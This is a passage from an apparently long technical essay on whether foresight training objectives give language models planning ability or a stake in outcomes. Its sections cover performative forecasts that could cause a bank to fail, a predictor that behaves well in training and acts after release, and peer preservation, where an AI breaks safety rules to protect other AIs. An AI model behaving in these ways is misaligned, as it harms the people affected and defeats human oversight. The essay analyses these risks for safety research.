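In one task, the models had to work out whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, which they did by counting through it in writing. Just before a model counted the last digit, the probe's accuracy on the answer was 51% for both models, about chance. Just after, it was 94% for Qwen3-32B and 97% for the smaller model. Neither model had worked out the answer ahead of its written count, even though the whole sequence was in the prompt from the start.

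Predictions also got worse for tokens further ahead, except in tasks where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. The probes couldn't reliably predict how long the reasoning would be, unless its length followed the length of the input. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a short planning horizon.

The researchers did find early signs of the answer to easier questions. When the first five tokens of reasoning already indicated one answer with high confidence, they stopped the reasoning and had the model answer at once. Qwen3-32B could skip its reasoning on 16.2% of commonsense questions, while average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. It never skipped its reasoning on the counting task. The early signal was usually less accurate than the model's answers without any reasoning, so the researchers regard it as a rough impression rather than a finished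 plan.

These results fit together if foresight is limited more by the number of steps a prediction takes than by its distance in tokens. A rhyme may be eight words away, but the end of the first line determines its sound, and a network can find suitable words in one pass. The counting task takes too many successive steps for one pass, even though the answer may be only a few tokens away, and the models were close to guessing on it without written reasoning. They seem to prepare what they can compute in a single pass and rely on their own written text for the rest.

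If this also holds for larger models, their longest calculations have to go through text that people can read. Latent lookahead would weaken that constraint by moving some intermediate steps into hidden states.

### Benchmarks at one to eight billion parameters

Since next-token models already prepare for rhymes and articles, foresight objectives have less to add in ordinary text than on the star graph. Microsoft researchers tested this in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They averaged accuracy over eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and the differences were very small:

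| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Perplexity on similar text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token prediction | 58.82 | 10.52 |
| Multi-token, one extra token | 58.73 | 10.90 |
| Multi-token, two extra tokens | 58.69 | 11.00 |
| Next-latent, one step | 58.79 | 10.83 |
| Next-latent, two steps | 59.21 | 10.88 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the next-token loss, so lower is better. All four foresight models predicted the next token slightly less well than the ordinary model, as we would expect when objectives compete for a network's limited capacity. Two-step next-latent prediction had the best average accuracy, but it led by only 0.39 percentage points and didn't score highest on every benchmark.

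A further experiment by Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, used larger models and a different target. They argue that the informative part of a text's future may lie well beyond the next few tokens, and that adding a head for every later token would be impractical. Their solution is to predict one summary of everything that follows. They first train a second model to read text from right to left. Its hidden state after reading from the end back to position $t+2$ becomes the summary $s_t$, and an extra head on the main model learns to predict it:

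$$L = L_{\text{next-token}} + \mathbb{E}_t\,\big\|A(w_{1:t}) - s_t\big\|^2$$

Here $A(w_{1:t})$ is the extra head's output. The summary depends only on the true text and a model that has finished training, so the main model can't make its target easier by changing what follows.

The next table gives results for models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The multi-token models predicted one extra token. For mathematics and code, a problem counts as solved if any of sixteen attempts succeeds.

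| Benchmark (% correct) | Next-token | Multi-token | DeepSeek's version | Future summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder ones) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 42.6 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.5 | 35.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
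| HumanEval+ (programming) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 52.6 | 54.1 |

Multi-token prediction raised scores on programming and science questions but lowered both mathematics scores. This weakens the case that it adds a general ability to plan, since mathematics should need planning at least as much. Training with future summaries scored higher than next-token prediction on five of the six benchmarks and slightly lower on GSM8K.

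The case for future summaries is weaker than it looks from the table. Training the right-to-left model roughly doubles the total computation, and Mahajan and colleagues didn't give the next-token model a comparable increase. The ranking also changed with model size, since DeepSeek's version did best on four of the six benchmarks at 3 billion parameters but was far behind on the science questions at 8 billion. The scores average three random seeds, but most of the standard errors on the science questions are zero. The seeds therefore probably changed only how the software sampled answers, and we don't know how much the results would change if the models were trained again.

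Looking further ahead did not help by itself. Accuracy on GSM8K was 67.8% when the extra head predicted the nearest extra token, but 59.8% when it had to predict a token chosen at random from the next 32. Most individual words 30 tokens ahead are probably too hard to predict for the network to learn much from trying.

### Correct turns on an incorrect map

Benchmarks can also miss errors in what a model has learned about the structure of its subject. The next-latent researchers trained models on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan, where they could compare the results with the real street map. Given the correct start of a route, each model's most likely next turn was legal 100% of the time, regardless of the loss used in training.

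The researchers then gave the models pairs of different routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination. Since the best way onward doesn't depend on how the taxi got there, a model with a consistent map should continue both routes identically. The multi-token model did so in 64% of cases, no better than the next-token model's 65%. The next-latent model did so in 71%. Maps reconstructed from the models' routes also contained streets that don't exist, though the next-latent model's map had fewer of them.

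Multi-token training made the model more robust to detours. It completed 95% of new trips legally when random detours were forced on it at 75% of the turns, compared with 85% for the next-token model. Learning to predict eight tokens ahead apparently helped the network recover from detours without giving it a consistent map. Better lookahead on familiar routes is therefore weak evidence that a model could plan reliably in situations its training data doesn't cover.

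### Which released models use these losses

Besides DeepSeek-V3 and the models that share its design, Mahajan and colleagues name Qwen-3 as a large system trained with multi-token prediction. It isn't clear that every Qwen-3 model was trained this way, so we can't count Qwen3-32B's short horizon as a result about foresight training. Developers of the leading closed models rarely disclose their pretraining loss functions, so we don't know how many of those models have had foresight training.

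DeepSeek says in its technical report that it added the extra module mainly to improve quality, and that the module can also speed up generation. Its own comparisons showed gains on most benchmarks, but the 8-billion-parameter results above only partly support that finding.

The speed benefit is easier to establish. In the 1.3-billion-parameter experiment, drafting one extra token made generation about 1.4 times as fast, and drafting two made it about 1.7 times. The next-latent model, with its longer drafts, ranged from 2.4 times as fast on code to 3.3 times on books.

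## Where could a stake in outcomes arise before reinforcement learning?

The argument that foresight training gives a model no stake in outcomes assumes that the training data doesn't depend on the model. Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the web, where language models now write a growing share of the text, which casts doubt on that assumption. The argument also assumes that a model won't acquire a motive to influence events if training gives it no incentive to do so. Either assumption could fail before reinforcement learning begins.

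### Training on text from earlier models

Suppose a developer releases a model, people post its outputs online, and the developer trains the next model on them. The new training run still has no gradient towards influence, because the old outputs are fixed by the time it starts and the new model's predictions can't change them.

Influence can still enter between runs, because people don't post everything a model writes. Let $r(w)$ be the average number of times people repost a text $w$ that the old model, with parameters $\theta$, has written. A new model with parameters $\theta'$, trained on the reposted texts, maximizes

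$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P_\theta}\big[r(w)\,\ln P_{\theta'}(w)\big]$$

If the new model starts from the old one's parameters, its first update follows the gradient at $\theta'=\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P_\theta}\big[r(w)\,\nabla_\theta\ln P_\theta(w)\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P_\theta}[r(w)]$$

The right side is the direction that raises the average number of reposts fastest. A simple reinforcement-learning method with reposts as its reward would make the same update. So ordinary next-token prediction on outputs that people have filtered can reinforce a kind of text for its effect on readers, even though the loss has no term for readers.

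Suppose a model starts 60% of its texts with A and 40% with B, and people repost the B texts twice as often. A successor that predicts the reposted texts perfectly will start 57% of its texts with B. Over the next two generations, B's share will rise to 73% and then 84%. Each model predicts its own corpus accurately, but successive models increasingly produce what people share most. Human writing limits this shift. If half of every corpus consists of human texts, 40% of which start with B, B's share levels off at about 56%.

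Without a filter, $r$ is constant and the right side of the equation is zero. Repeatedly retraining a model on its own outputs then does not, on average, make any kind of text more likely. But a rare continuation that is missing from one sample by chance may disappear from all later models, so over many generations the text becomes more uniform and easier to predict. This loss of variety could be mistaken for steering towards predictable futures.

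Even training on a corpus filtered for popular texts need not give a model a motive, because the model can fit the corpus by copying its style without predicting how any reader will react.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A model's predictions can also change events, in which case researchers call them performative. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that any authoritative economic forecast would alter economic activity and so invalidate itself. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the property website Zillow, whose price estimates affect what houses sell for.

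Suppose a widely trusted model publishes the probability that a certain bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 50%, depositors leave their money in the bank, and it fails 5% of the time. Otherwise, they withdraw their money, and it fails 99% of the time. Forecasts of 5% and 99% are both calibrated, meaning that the bank fails as often as the forecast indicates. But the expected loss is 0.29 bits for the 5% forecast and only 0.08 bits for the 99% forecast. A forecaster that optimized only for its own accuracy, and could predict how depositors would react, would therefore publish 99%.

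Ordinary training doesn't push a model from the first forecast to the second. If the records come from months with low forecasts, the model learns 5%. After its release the bank again fails 5% of the time, so retraining leaves the forecast where it was. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this loop as two alternating steps, in which developers optimize a model and its deployment then shifts the data. We can write the retraining step as

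$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim D_{\theta_t}}[\ell(\theta;w)]$$

where $D_{\theta_t}$ is the data that the previous model's release produced. The new parameters $\theta$ appear only in the loss. They would also appear in the data if developers minimized what *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls performative risk, which takes account of how a model's predictions change future data:

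$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim D_\theta}[\ell(\theta;w)]$$

The gradient of this quantity includes the steering term that is missing when the data are fixed. In the bank example, the quantity is lowest at the forecast of 99%.

Developers could favour that forecast without computing such a gradient. Suppose several companies release forecasters and customers keep whichever has the best record. A model that gave 99% by accident would outperform its honest rivals, and its successors would probably inherit the tendency. In this example, the incentive to ruin the bank comes from selection across training runs, not from any single run.

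Calibration doesn't protect against this. According to *Performative Prediction*, if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, some forecast will match the outcome it causes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) adds that we can find such forecasts efficiently, even under much stricter tests than simple calibration, but that they aren't always desirable.

### When selection reveals a hidden incentive

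Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection has this effect. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change an algorithm causes in its own inputs. They call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, and "revealed" if the learner would pick it up given enough capacity and experience. Only a revealed incentive is a training incentive, because training doesn't reinforce the behaviour while the incentive stays hidden.

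In one of two simple "unit tests", a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. If the learner isn't trying to influence the numbers, its best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes all of the other number's variance at the next step. A learner fails the test if it exploits this.

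Learners trained with plain gradient descent passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, although the loss was the same. Gradient descent changes a prediction only to reduce its current error, whereas the copying step favours learners that have made their own task easier.

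In the other test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the present round but reduces the next round's reward by a full point. Training counted only the present reward, so a learner that ignores the future should defect. Basic policy-gradient training did produce defectors, and adding population-based training again led to many failures.

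Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each move from experience, failed without any selection between learners. In three of five runs, it settled into cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the learner usually repeating its last move. Most of its experience of defecting came after it had just defected, when defecting earns −0.5, and most of its experience of cooperating came after it had just cooperated, when cooperating earns 0. So cooperating looked at least as good as defecting, even though the method gave no weight to future rewards. This can happen only if the learner's moves affect its later inputs, which they can't do in pretraining on a fixed corpus.

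The researchers also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner between copies of the environment so that another learner benefits from any investment in the future. In both tests this brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level seen with plain training, although groups of ten learners under very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work well in a simulated news service, where showing an article made readers more interested in its topic and changed which readers came back. In that simulation, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also shifted readers' interests further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so the weaker ones apparently couldn't exploit the incentive.

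Developers of language models also select between runs when they compare settings and saved versions. Comparing them on fixed text creates no pressure to influence outcomes, but comparing them by usage or customer ratings after release can. Selection between whole models is probably a weak pressure for now, because Krueger and colleagues found that failures became more common with larger populations and more frequent selection, and the industry releases fairly few major models a year. Filtering individual outputs involves far more candidates, often millions.

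### Is the model steering or imitating?

One of the test's designers later proposed applying the prisoner's dilemma to pretrained language models. This is difficult because the test was built to evaluate training methods, not finished models. Researchers could explain the game in a prompt, but the answer might depend on the wording. They could instead fine-tune the model on the game, rewarding only the present round, and see whether it still cooperates with its future self. The proposer would regard such cooperation as fairly strong evidence that the model is malign. That conclusion seems too quick given the Q-learning result, because the fine-tuning method might produce the cooperation by itself. An untrained network put through the same fine-tuning would be a useful control.

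Another objection is that the model may only be imitating an agent, since its training text contains many examples of people planning ahead and some discussion of the prisoner's dilemma. One suggestion is to run the test in an invented language, far enough from the training data that simple imitation wouldn't carry over. Another is to look for behaviour that persists across a surprisingly wide range of prompts. If the model is only imitating a character, its behaviour should change when the prompt gives it a different one.

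Two alignment researchers ran into a similar problem in 2022, when they looked for steering behaviour in OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Their prompts asked the model to choose with equal probability between two options labelled A and B. One option was a polite offer of help, and the other contained profanity or false claims. The researchers measured only the probabilities of the two letters, which are neutral in themselves. They used more than a thousand prompts, combining about 32 pairs of options with about 25 templates.

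Three of the four InstructGPT models clearly favoured the letter of the harmless option, compared with the original GPT-3 models and with control prompts. The offensive words were already in the prompt next to their letter, so a model could avoid the letter because of those words, without considering any later token. The researchers noticed this simpler explanation after first taking the result as a sign that the models were avoiding text they would otherwise have to write later.

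The result is still interesting because most of these models hadn't been through reinforcement learning. OpenAI had trained them to imitate human demonstrations and model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. This is the reposting example with raters in place of readers, where $r(w)$ is one for a top-rated answer and zero for the rest. A judgement on the whole answer can therefore affect the first token even when the training method is ordinary imitation.

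When the researchers published their first results, they were still working on a follow-up with prompts that would make the model repeat the chosen option in full. If the bias grew when the model expected to write the offensive words itself, they would count that as evidence that it looks ahead to avoid them. A critic doubted that such a bias could reveal looking ahead. The critic said a competent model should avoid a neutral word that usually leads to an insult, whether a prompt tells it to be inoffensive, training has made it imitate a model with such a prompt, or reinforcement learning has penalized offensive conversations. The critic saw no reason to call the model myopic in some of these cases but not others.

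They also suggested a test that suits base models better. Suppose the word "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training data, and in one case it is followed by a strange symbol and then a long string of identical letters, which is very easy to predict once it has begun. An accurate model gives the symbol a probability of about one in 10,000 after "this", while a model that steers towards easy text would give it a higher probability. Suitable cases would be hard to find in a real corpus because of its size, but researchers could plant some in a small one. They could then train one model on it with next-token prediction and another with a foresight objective, and compare the two probabilities.

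### Could prediction alone produce goals?

The second premise could fail even if every text were fixed. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that a very capable predictor may come to choose its outputs for their consequences. To predict well, it must choose which inputs to attend to and which lines of thought to pursue, and training shapes these choices to improve accuracy. Once the predictor could influence people or the computer it runs on, it would naturally generalize to using those abilities for accuracy too.

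In the discussion that followed, a critic replied that gradient training discourages a network from distorting a prediction to make later ones easier. On fixed data, the distortion adds error now and brings no later gain, so training weakens whatever caused it. The essay's defender answered that a clever enough predictor would behave normally throughout training and act only after release. The critic responded that such a predictor would have to distinguish training from release almost perfectly from the start, because an earlier, clumsier version would sometimes act too soon and training would correct it. The critic also pointed out that a network could fit the training data and then do something absurd after release, such as show a picture of a paperclip, so fitting the data is no special reason to expect scheming.

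The critic has the stronger argument about motives that cause errors. But a motive that never gets a chance to act during training causes no errors, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to lose it. Whether such a motive would develop at all depends on whether the mechanism behind it is useful for something else, possibly for predicting people.

People write to persuade, bargain or get something done. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network trained on their writing learns the patterns by which they pursue these goals as well as facts about the world. Memorized patterns won't be enough to predict a difficult plan, so the network may need machinery that takes a goal and a situation and works out what to do, much as the writer did. This machinery may also have to work for writers who were never in the data. *Conditioning Predictive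 Models* (2023) notes that a predictor could produce text that no human it has seen could write, if its prompt implies that such a person will exist. The worry is that goal-directed machinery this general won't be used only for the characters it was built to predict.

The usual reply is that the goals belong to the writer depicted in the prompt. If the prompt describes a negotiator who wants a high price, the network plans how to get one, and if the prompt describes the buyer instead, it plans equally well for the buyer. On this view, training has produced a planner, and the context supplies the goal. Fornasiere and colleagues largely agree. They don't consider a language model goal-directed as a predictor of human text, but they think developers can easily make it so through later training or the software around it.

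That reply is convincing when the context specifies a goal. When it doesn't, the model has to infer one, and it will tend to infer what human writers usually want, which includes their own survival. *AI Safety* suggests that this could explain some misbehaviour that doesn't seem to serve the user's task, such as peer preservation, in which an AI system breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems. If the suggestion is right, a motive copied from human writing can shape a model's actions even when training gave the model no incentive to bring about the result.

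Foresight objectives probably make the planning machinery more likely to develop, or at least easier to learn, because they reward the network more directly for representing where a text is heading. They add no obvious reason for the network to plan toward the same goal every time. An imitated drive could still become more effective if the network planned better. None of the comparisons with next-token prediction by Huang, Hu, Noci, Mahajan and their respective colleagues tested for goals, so they don't show whether foresight training makes learned motives more common.

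### What Scientist AI requires

Bengio and colleagues reject ordinary pretraining for their own system because of the risk that a model will acquire drives by imitation. Their 2025 proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, recommended a non-agentic AI that could help with research and serve as a guardrail on AI agents. Their 2026 work sets out what would keep such a predictor indifferent to consequences.

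One group of conditions concerns the data, which must record a statement X as "author A wrote X". The system must also treat the truth of X as an unknown that may help explain why A wrote it, and estimate the probability that X is true. Users can then ask whether X is true instead of what a person would say about it. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model trained on that text would tend to repeat the claim, while their predictor would only learn more about the people who make it. These conditions should also weaken the reposting effect, since a popular sentence would enter the data as a record of what someone posted. Bengio and colleagues don't start from a pretrained language model because it has already learned to continue human text.

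Another condition, consequence-invariance, keeps the effects of a predictor's answers out of its own training. If developers later observe those effects, they may add them to a larger dataset for a future run, but only as ordinary records. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a strategy over several answers.

For performative predictions, the training questions specify the answer in advance. In the bank example, the system would be asked how likely a failure is if it announces 5%, and how likely if it announces 99%. Its released forecast $q$ for an event $y$, given information $x$, should then satisfy

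$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \text{do}(\tilde Q(y\mid x)=q)\big)$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's estimate, $\tilde Q$ is the forecast that the system releases, and "do" means that we set this forecast from outside instead of letting the predictor choose it. Both 5% and 99% satisfy the equation, so something has to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate software with explicit rules that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the answer that commits least about the future, which here would presumably be 5%, the less certain of the two. They admit that it remains an open problem to make sure the system judges such hypothetical announcements accurately. The system still influences whether the bank survives, but people can read the rule that decides how.

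Critics of the 2025 proposal objected that it draws too sharp a line between agents and predictors. A program that grades chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a player if someone always plays its top-rated move. A defender of the general approach replied that training methods lie on a spectrum. At one end is a system trained for years on a company's share price, and at the other is one whose training signal depends only on its outputs, not on their effects. Reinforcement learning for today's language models falls in between. The closer a method is to the share-price end, the more likely it is to produce a dangerous agent. Foresight objectives on fixed text belong at the safer end, however many tokens they score.

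The critic accepted the spectrum but added that if the safer methods need much more computing power to reach the same ability, the extra training might itself make accidental agency more likely. Nobody in the discussion knew how to work out the net effect. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes a more pessimistic prediction, that the system will fall into the same alignment failures as AI agents.

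Bengio and colleagues concede that their approach only partly solves the problem of hidden motives. Their system has to explain its reasoning in ordinary-language statements, and it checks the probability of each one. But an internal process could still encode beliefs that those statements leave out. As in their bound on dangerous predictors, they rely on the untested expectation that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They add that such errors should raise the loss.

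Scientist AI may also come too late to matter. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with Bengio, reports critics' concern that frontier systems are advancing too fast and cost too much to match. Commercial pressure could also make the proposal's conditions hard to meet. A company that followed them strictly could not switch to a new predictor on the grounds that it gave customers better results, because the consequences of past answers would then determine which predictor is kept.

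## Does reinforcement learning build on lookahead learned in pretraining?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for what its outputs lead to. In the form that Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examine in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the model receives a prompt $x$ and writes a whole answer $y$, including its reasoning, and a program checks the result. The reward $r$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training tries to raise the average reward:

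$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$. Developers still fix the prompts in advance, but the model now writes the text that training scores. The usual methods estimate the policy gradient from sampled answers:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

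A reinforcement learning update makes every token of a rewarded answer more likely, including an opening choice that helped only a thousand tokens later. Most methods first subtract the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, so answers that did worse than average become less likely.

This is the steering term from the gradient for texts that depend on the network, with reward in place of loss. It is the only term in this kind of reward training and is absent from prediction on fixed text, where the gradient has only the other term.

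Take the prefix that continues with A in 60% of texts and B in 40%. Suppose the model's answers turn out to be correct 10% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B. The next-token loss is lowest when B gets 40%, so at that point it pushes in neither direction. If $z$ is B's score minus A's, the reward gradient at the same point is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z}=0.4\times0.6\times(0.5-0.1)=0.096$$

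It stays positive as long as both tokens have some probability, so B's share keeps growing. Training now favours B because of what tends to follow it, so the model has a stake in outcomes in the sense of a training incentive. The reward determines which outcomes this incentive covers. For a mathematics problem they end with the checker's verdict, while for a task with tools they can include anything the model changes before scoring.

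### How foresight could feed into reward

People who worry about foresight training expect it to give a base model better internal forecasts of where a plan leads, before reinforcement learning begins. A model with better forecasts would more often sample a long plan that works, and reward would then strengthen such plans and the computations that produce them. Each step is plausible, but none follows from the one before.

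To show that the forecasts improve, researchers need to test base models that differ only in their pretraining loss on the kind of task that developers later reward. Existing comparisons show large gains on some puzzles and small, uneven gains on ordinary benchmarks.

Better forecasts also don't guarantee better plans. In the beginners' chess game, a more accurate predictor gives Black's blunder a higher probability. Foresight training should make good plans more common only where the training texts contain good plans that an ordinary model fails to reproduce. To test this, researchers could sample many answers from both base models before any reward training and count the successes. Even a modest difference could matter a lot, because reward training needs successes to reinforce. With four attempts at each problem, a model that succeeds 1% of the time produces at least one success on about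 4% of problems, while a model that succeeds 5% of the time does so on about 19%. But this advantage might only make training faster, and both models could still reach the same performance.

Reward also may not strengthen lookahead. It reinforces whatever the successful answers have in common, which could be a memorized pattern or a habit of checking the result. To test this, researchers would have to give both models the same reward training and see whether the gap between them grew or closed. They would then have to disable the internal forecasts to see whether success depended on them.

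A language model can use forecasts to pursue a goal without being trained on rewards itself. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) showed this in *Planning without Search*, where they used offline reinforcement learning to train a small network on recorded interactions. Given a situation, a strategy and a possible future, the network estimated how likely that future was. In one persuasion example, it gave a 40% chance that an appeal to credibility would reassure the listener and a 30% chance that the listener would distrust the speaker for being vague. A language model then used such estimates to revise its strategy. On tasks including web navigation and persuasion, the combination did better than agents fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

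So a forecaster trained on fixed data can improve an agent's choices once someone supplies a goal. But the forecaster in this experiment was built for that purpose, and a network trained to predict a few extra tokens may not contain one that is as easy to use.

### Does reward select abilities or create them?

Yue and colleagues tested whether reward training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They gave base models and their reward-trained versions $k$ attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@$k$. The reward-trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version at 128 attempts.

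A model given many attempts can guess the right answer by chance, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest school-mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly, the model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. They conclude that the base models could already produce the reward-trained models' solutions, and that training mainly made those solutions more likely to appear.

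A model can improve on average while becoming less likely to solve some problems. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem on 2% of its attempts, which gives it a 92% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. If reward training teaches the model to favour an approach that works on most other problems, its success rate on this one might drop to 0.1%, and its chance of solving it within 128 attempts would fall to 12%.

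Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) derived a similar loss of range in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They treated planning as finding a path through a fixed graph, which the model must learn from example paths. Supervised training on those examples reproduces frequencies. If $N(g,u,v)$ counts how often a path to goal $g$ goes from node $u$ to node $v$, the best predictor moves to $v$ with probability

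$$\frac{N(g,u,v)}{\sum_{v'}N(g,u,v')}$$

If no example passes through $u$ on the way to $g$, the loss doesn't constrain the prediction there, even if the examples contain every edge the model would need.

Researchers proved that rewarding correct paths with 1 and all others with 0 amounts to supervised training on the correct paths the model has just generated. Reward training has an advantage because the model sometimes generates correct paths that were missing from the original examples, and the next update trains it on those paths. In their experiments with a one-layer transformer, further supervised training on the original examples lowered accuracy on new pairs of nodes, while reward training raised it.

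The model also used fewer and fewer paths, even after it reached perfect accuracy on the training pairs, and eventually produced only one for each pair. Continued training then lowered accuracy on new pairs. Q-learning preserved several correct paths, but only when the researchers rewarded individual steps as well as the outcome.

This theory describes how a model learns a map, and it assumes each prediction depends only on the current node and the goal. It therefore explains how reward can add routes but doesn't model the lookahead that foresight objectives are supposed to teach.

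One of its results does show how strongly the base model can shape what reward achieves. Developers often penalize divergence from the base model, with a weight $\lambda$. At a stable point, any step that still has some probability satisfies

$$q(v)\;\propto\;q_{\text{base}}(v)\,e^{\,p(v)/\lambda}$$

where $q(v)$ is the trained model's probability of step $v$, $q_{\text{base}}(v)$ is the base model's, and $p(v)$ is the chance that a path through $v$ succeeds. Let $\lambda$ be 0.2, and suppose one step always leads to success and the alternatives never do. If the base model gave that step 1%, training raises it to 60%. If the base model gave it 0.01%, it reaches only 1.5%. A pretraining loss that made the right step somewhat less rare could therefore have a large effect after reward training.

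*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that base models differ in this respect. The researchers gave two base models with 3 billion parameters the same reward training on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B only 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its intermediate results and abandoned failing attempts much more often than Llama.

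The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on a few kinds of worked examples before repeating the reward training. Examples that showed backtracking brought it up to Qwen's level. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed the same habits, while examples with blank reasoning of the same length left Llama at around 30 to 35%. Llama had apparently lacked a way of searching that reward could reinforce.

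Reward strengthened only some kinds of planning. When the examples showed all four habits the researchers studied, training made the model check its work and backtrack more, but set subgoals and reason backwards from the target less. Backward reasoning most resembles what foresight objectives teach on the star graph. Trying combinations and checking them was apparently enough on Countdown.

Two papers argue that reward training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that a model learns nothing in standard training from a problem if none of its sampled answers is correct, and proposes a curriculum to overcome this. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training can improve simple skills separately until the model can combine them into solutions that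 the base model never produced. It cites experiments on synthetic tasks such as Countdown in which pass@$k$ rose substantially after reward training.

If a problem takes twenty steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, too rarely for any practical number of samples to reveal the ability. If training on shorter problems raises accuracy on each step to 90%, the model solves the long problem 12% of the time. Whether this is amplification or a new ability is partly a matter of definition, since the solution always had some probability, but for a developer the model can now solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

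A curriculum may help models learn much deeper lookahead. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained small transformers on star graphs and scored only the first step, so a partly correct plan received no credit. When all the training paths had the same length, the networks learned at most three steps of lookahead, whereas earlier researchers had reached at least fifteen by mixing short and long paths. These networks learned by next-token prediction, but reinforcement learning has the same difficulty when it rewards only complete success.

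If reinforcement learning mostly selects from what a base model can already do, the base model sets the limit, and a pretraining loss that raises that limit could have lasting consequences. If reinforcement learning can build long plans out of simple skills, developers can get those plans from an ordinary base model, and the pretraining loss matters less. The finding that reinforcement learning only amplifies existing abilities is therefore no reason to worry less about foresight training.

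### A diffusion model learns Sudoku

The largest published gains from reward training on a model with a foresight objective come from LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion model. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (Raajesh, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collects the results and adds a new method. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved when the model has 256 tokens for its answer. The first row is the model before reward training, and each of the other rows is the model after training with a different method.

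| Reward training | Sudoku | Countdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.7 | 16.8 |
| d1 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| wd1 | 32.1 | 52.3 |
| UniGRPO | 67.0 | 43.0 |
| SPG | 94.0 | 70.7 |
| Raajesh and colleagues | 94.9 | 71.4 |

These methods exist because the policy gradient needs the probability of an answer, and a diffusion model can reach the same answer by filling its blanks in many different orders. SPG works with an upper and a lower bound on that probability. Raajesh and colleagues instead follow the steps the model actually took, and treat the choice of which blanks to fill as part of its behaviour:

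$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[r\sum_{t}\big(\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(\text{positions}_t)+\nabla_\theta\ln \pi_\theta(\text{tokens}_t)\big)\Big]$$

When an answer is correct, the first part of the sum reinforces the order in which the model filled it in. Adding this part raised mathematics and programming scores by roughly two to four points over an otherwise identical method. A diffusion model can therefore learn from reward which part of a problem to settle first, a choice that an ordinary language model doesn't have when it writes its answer.

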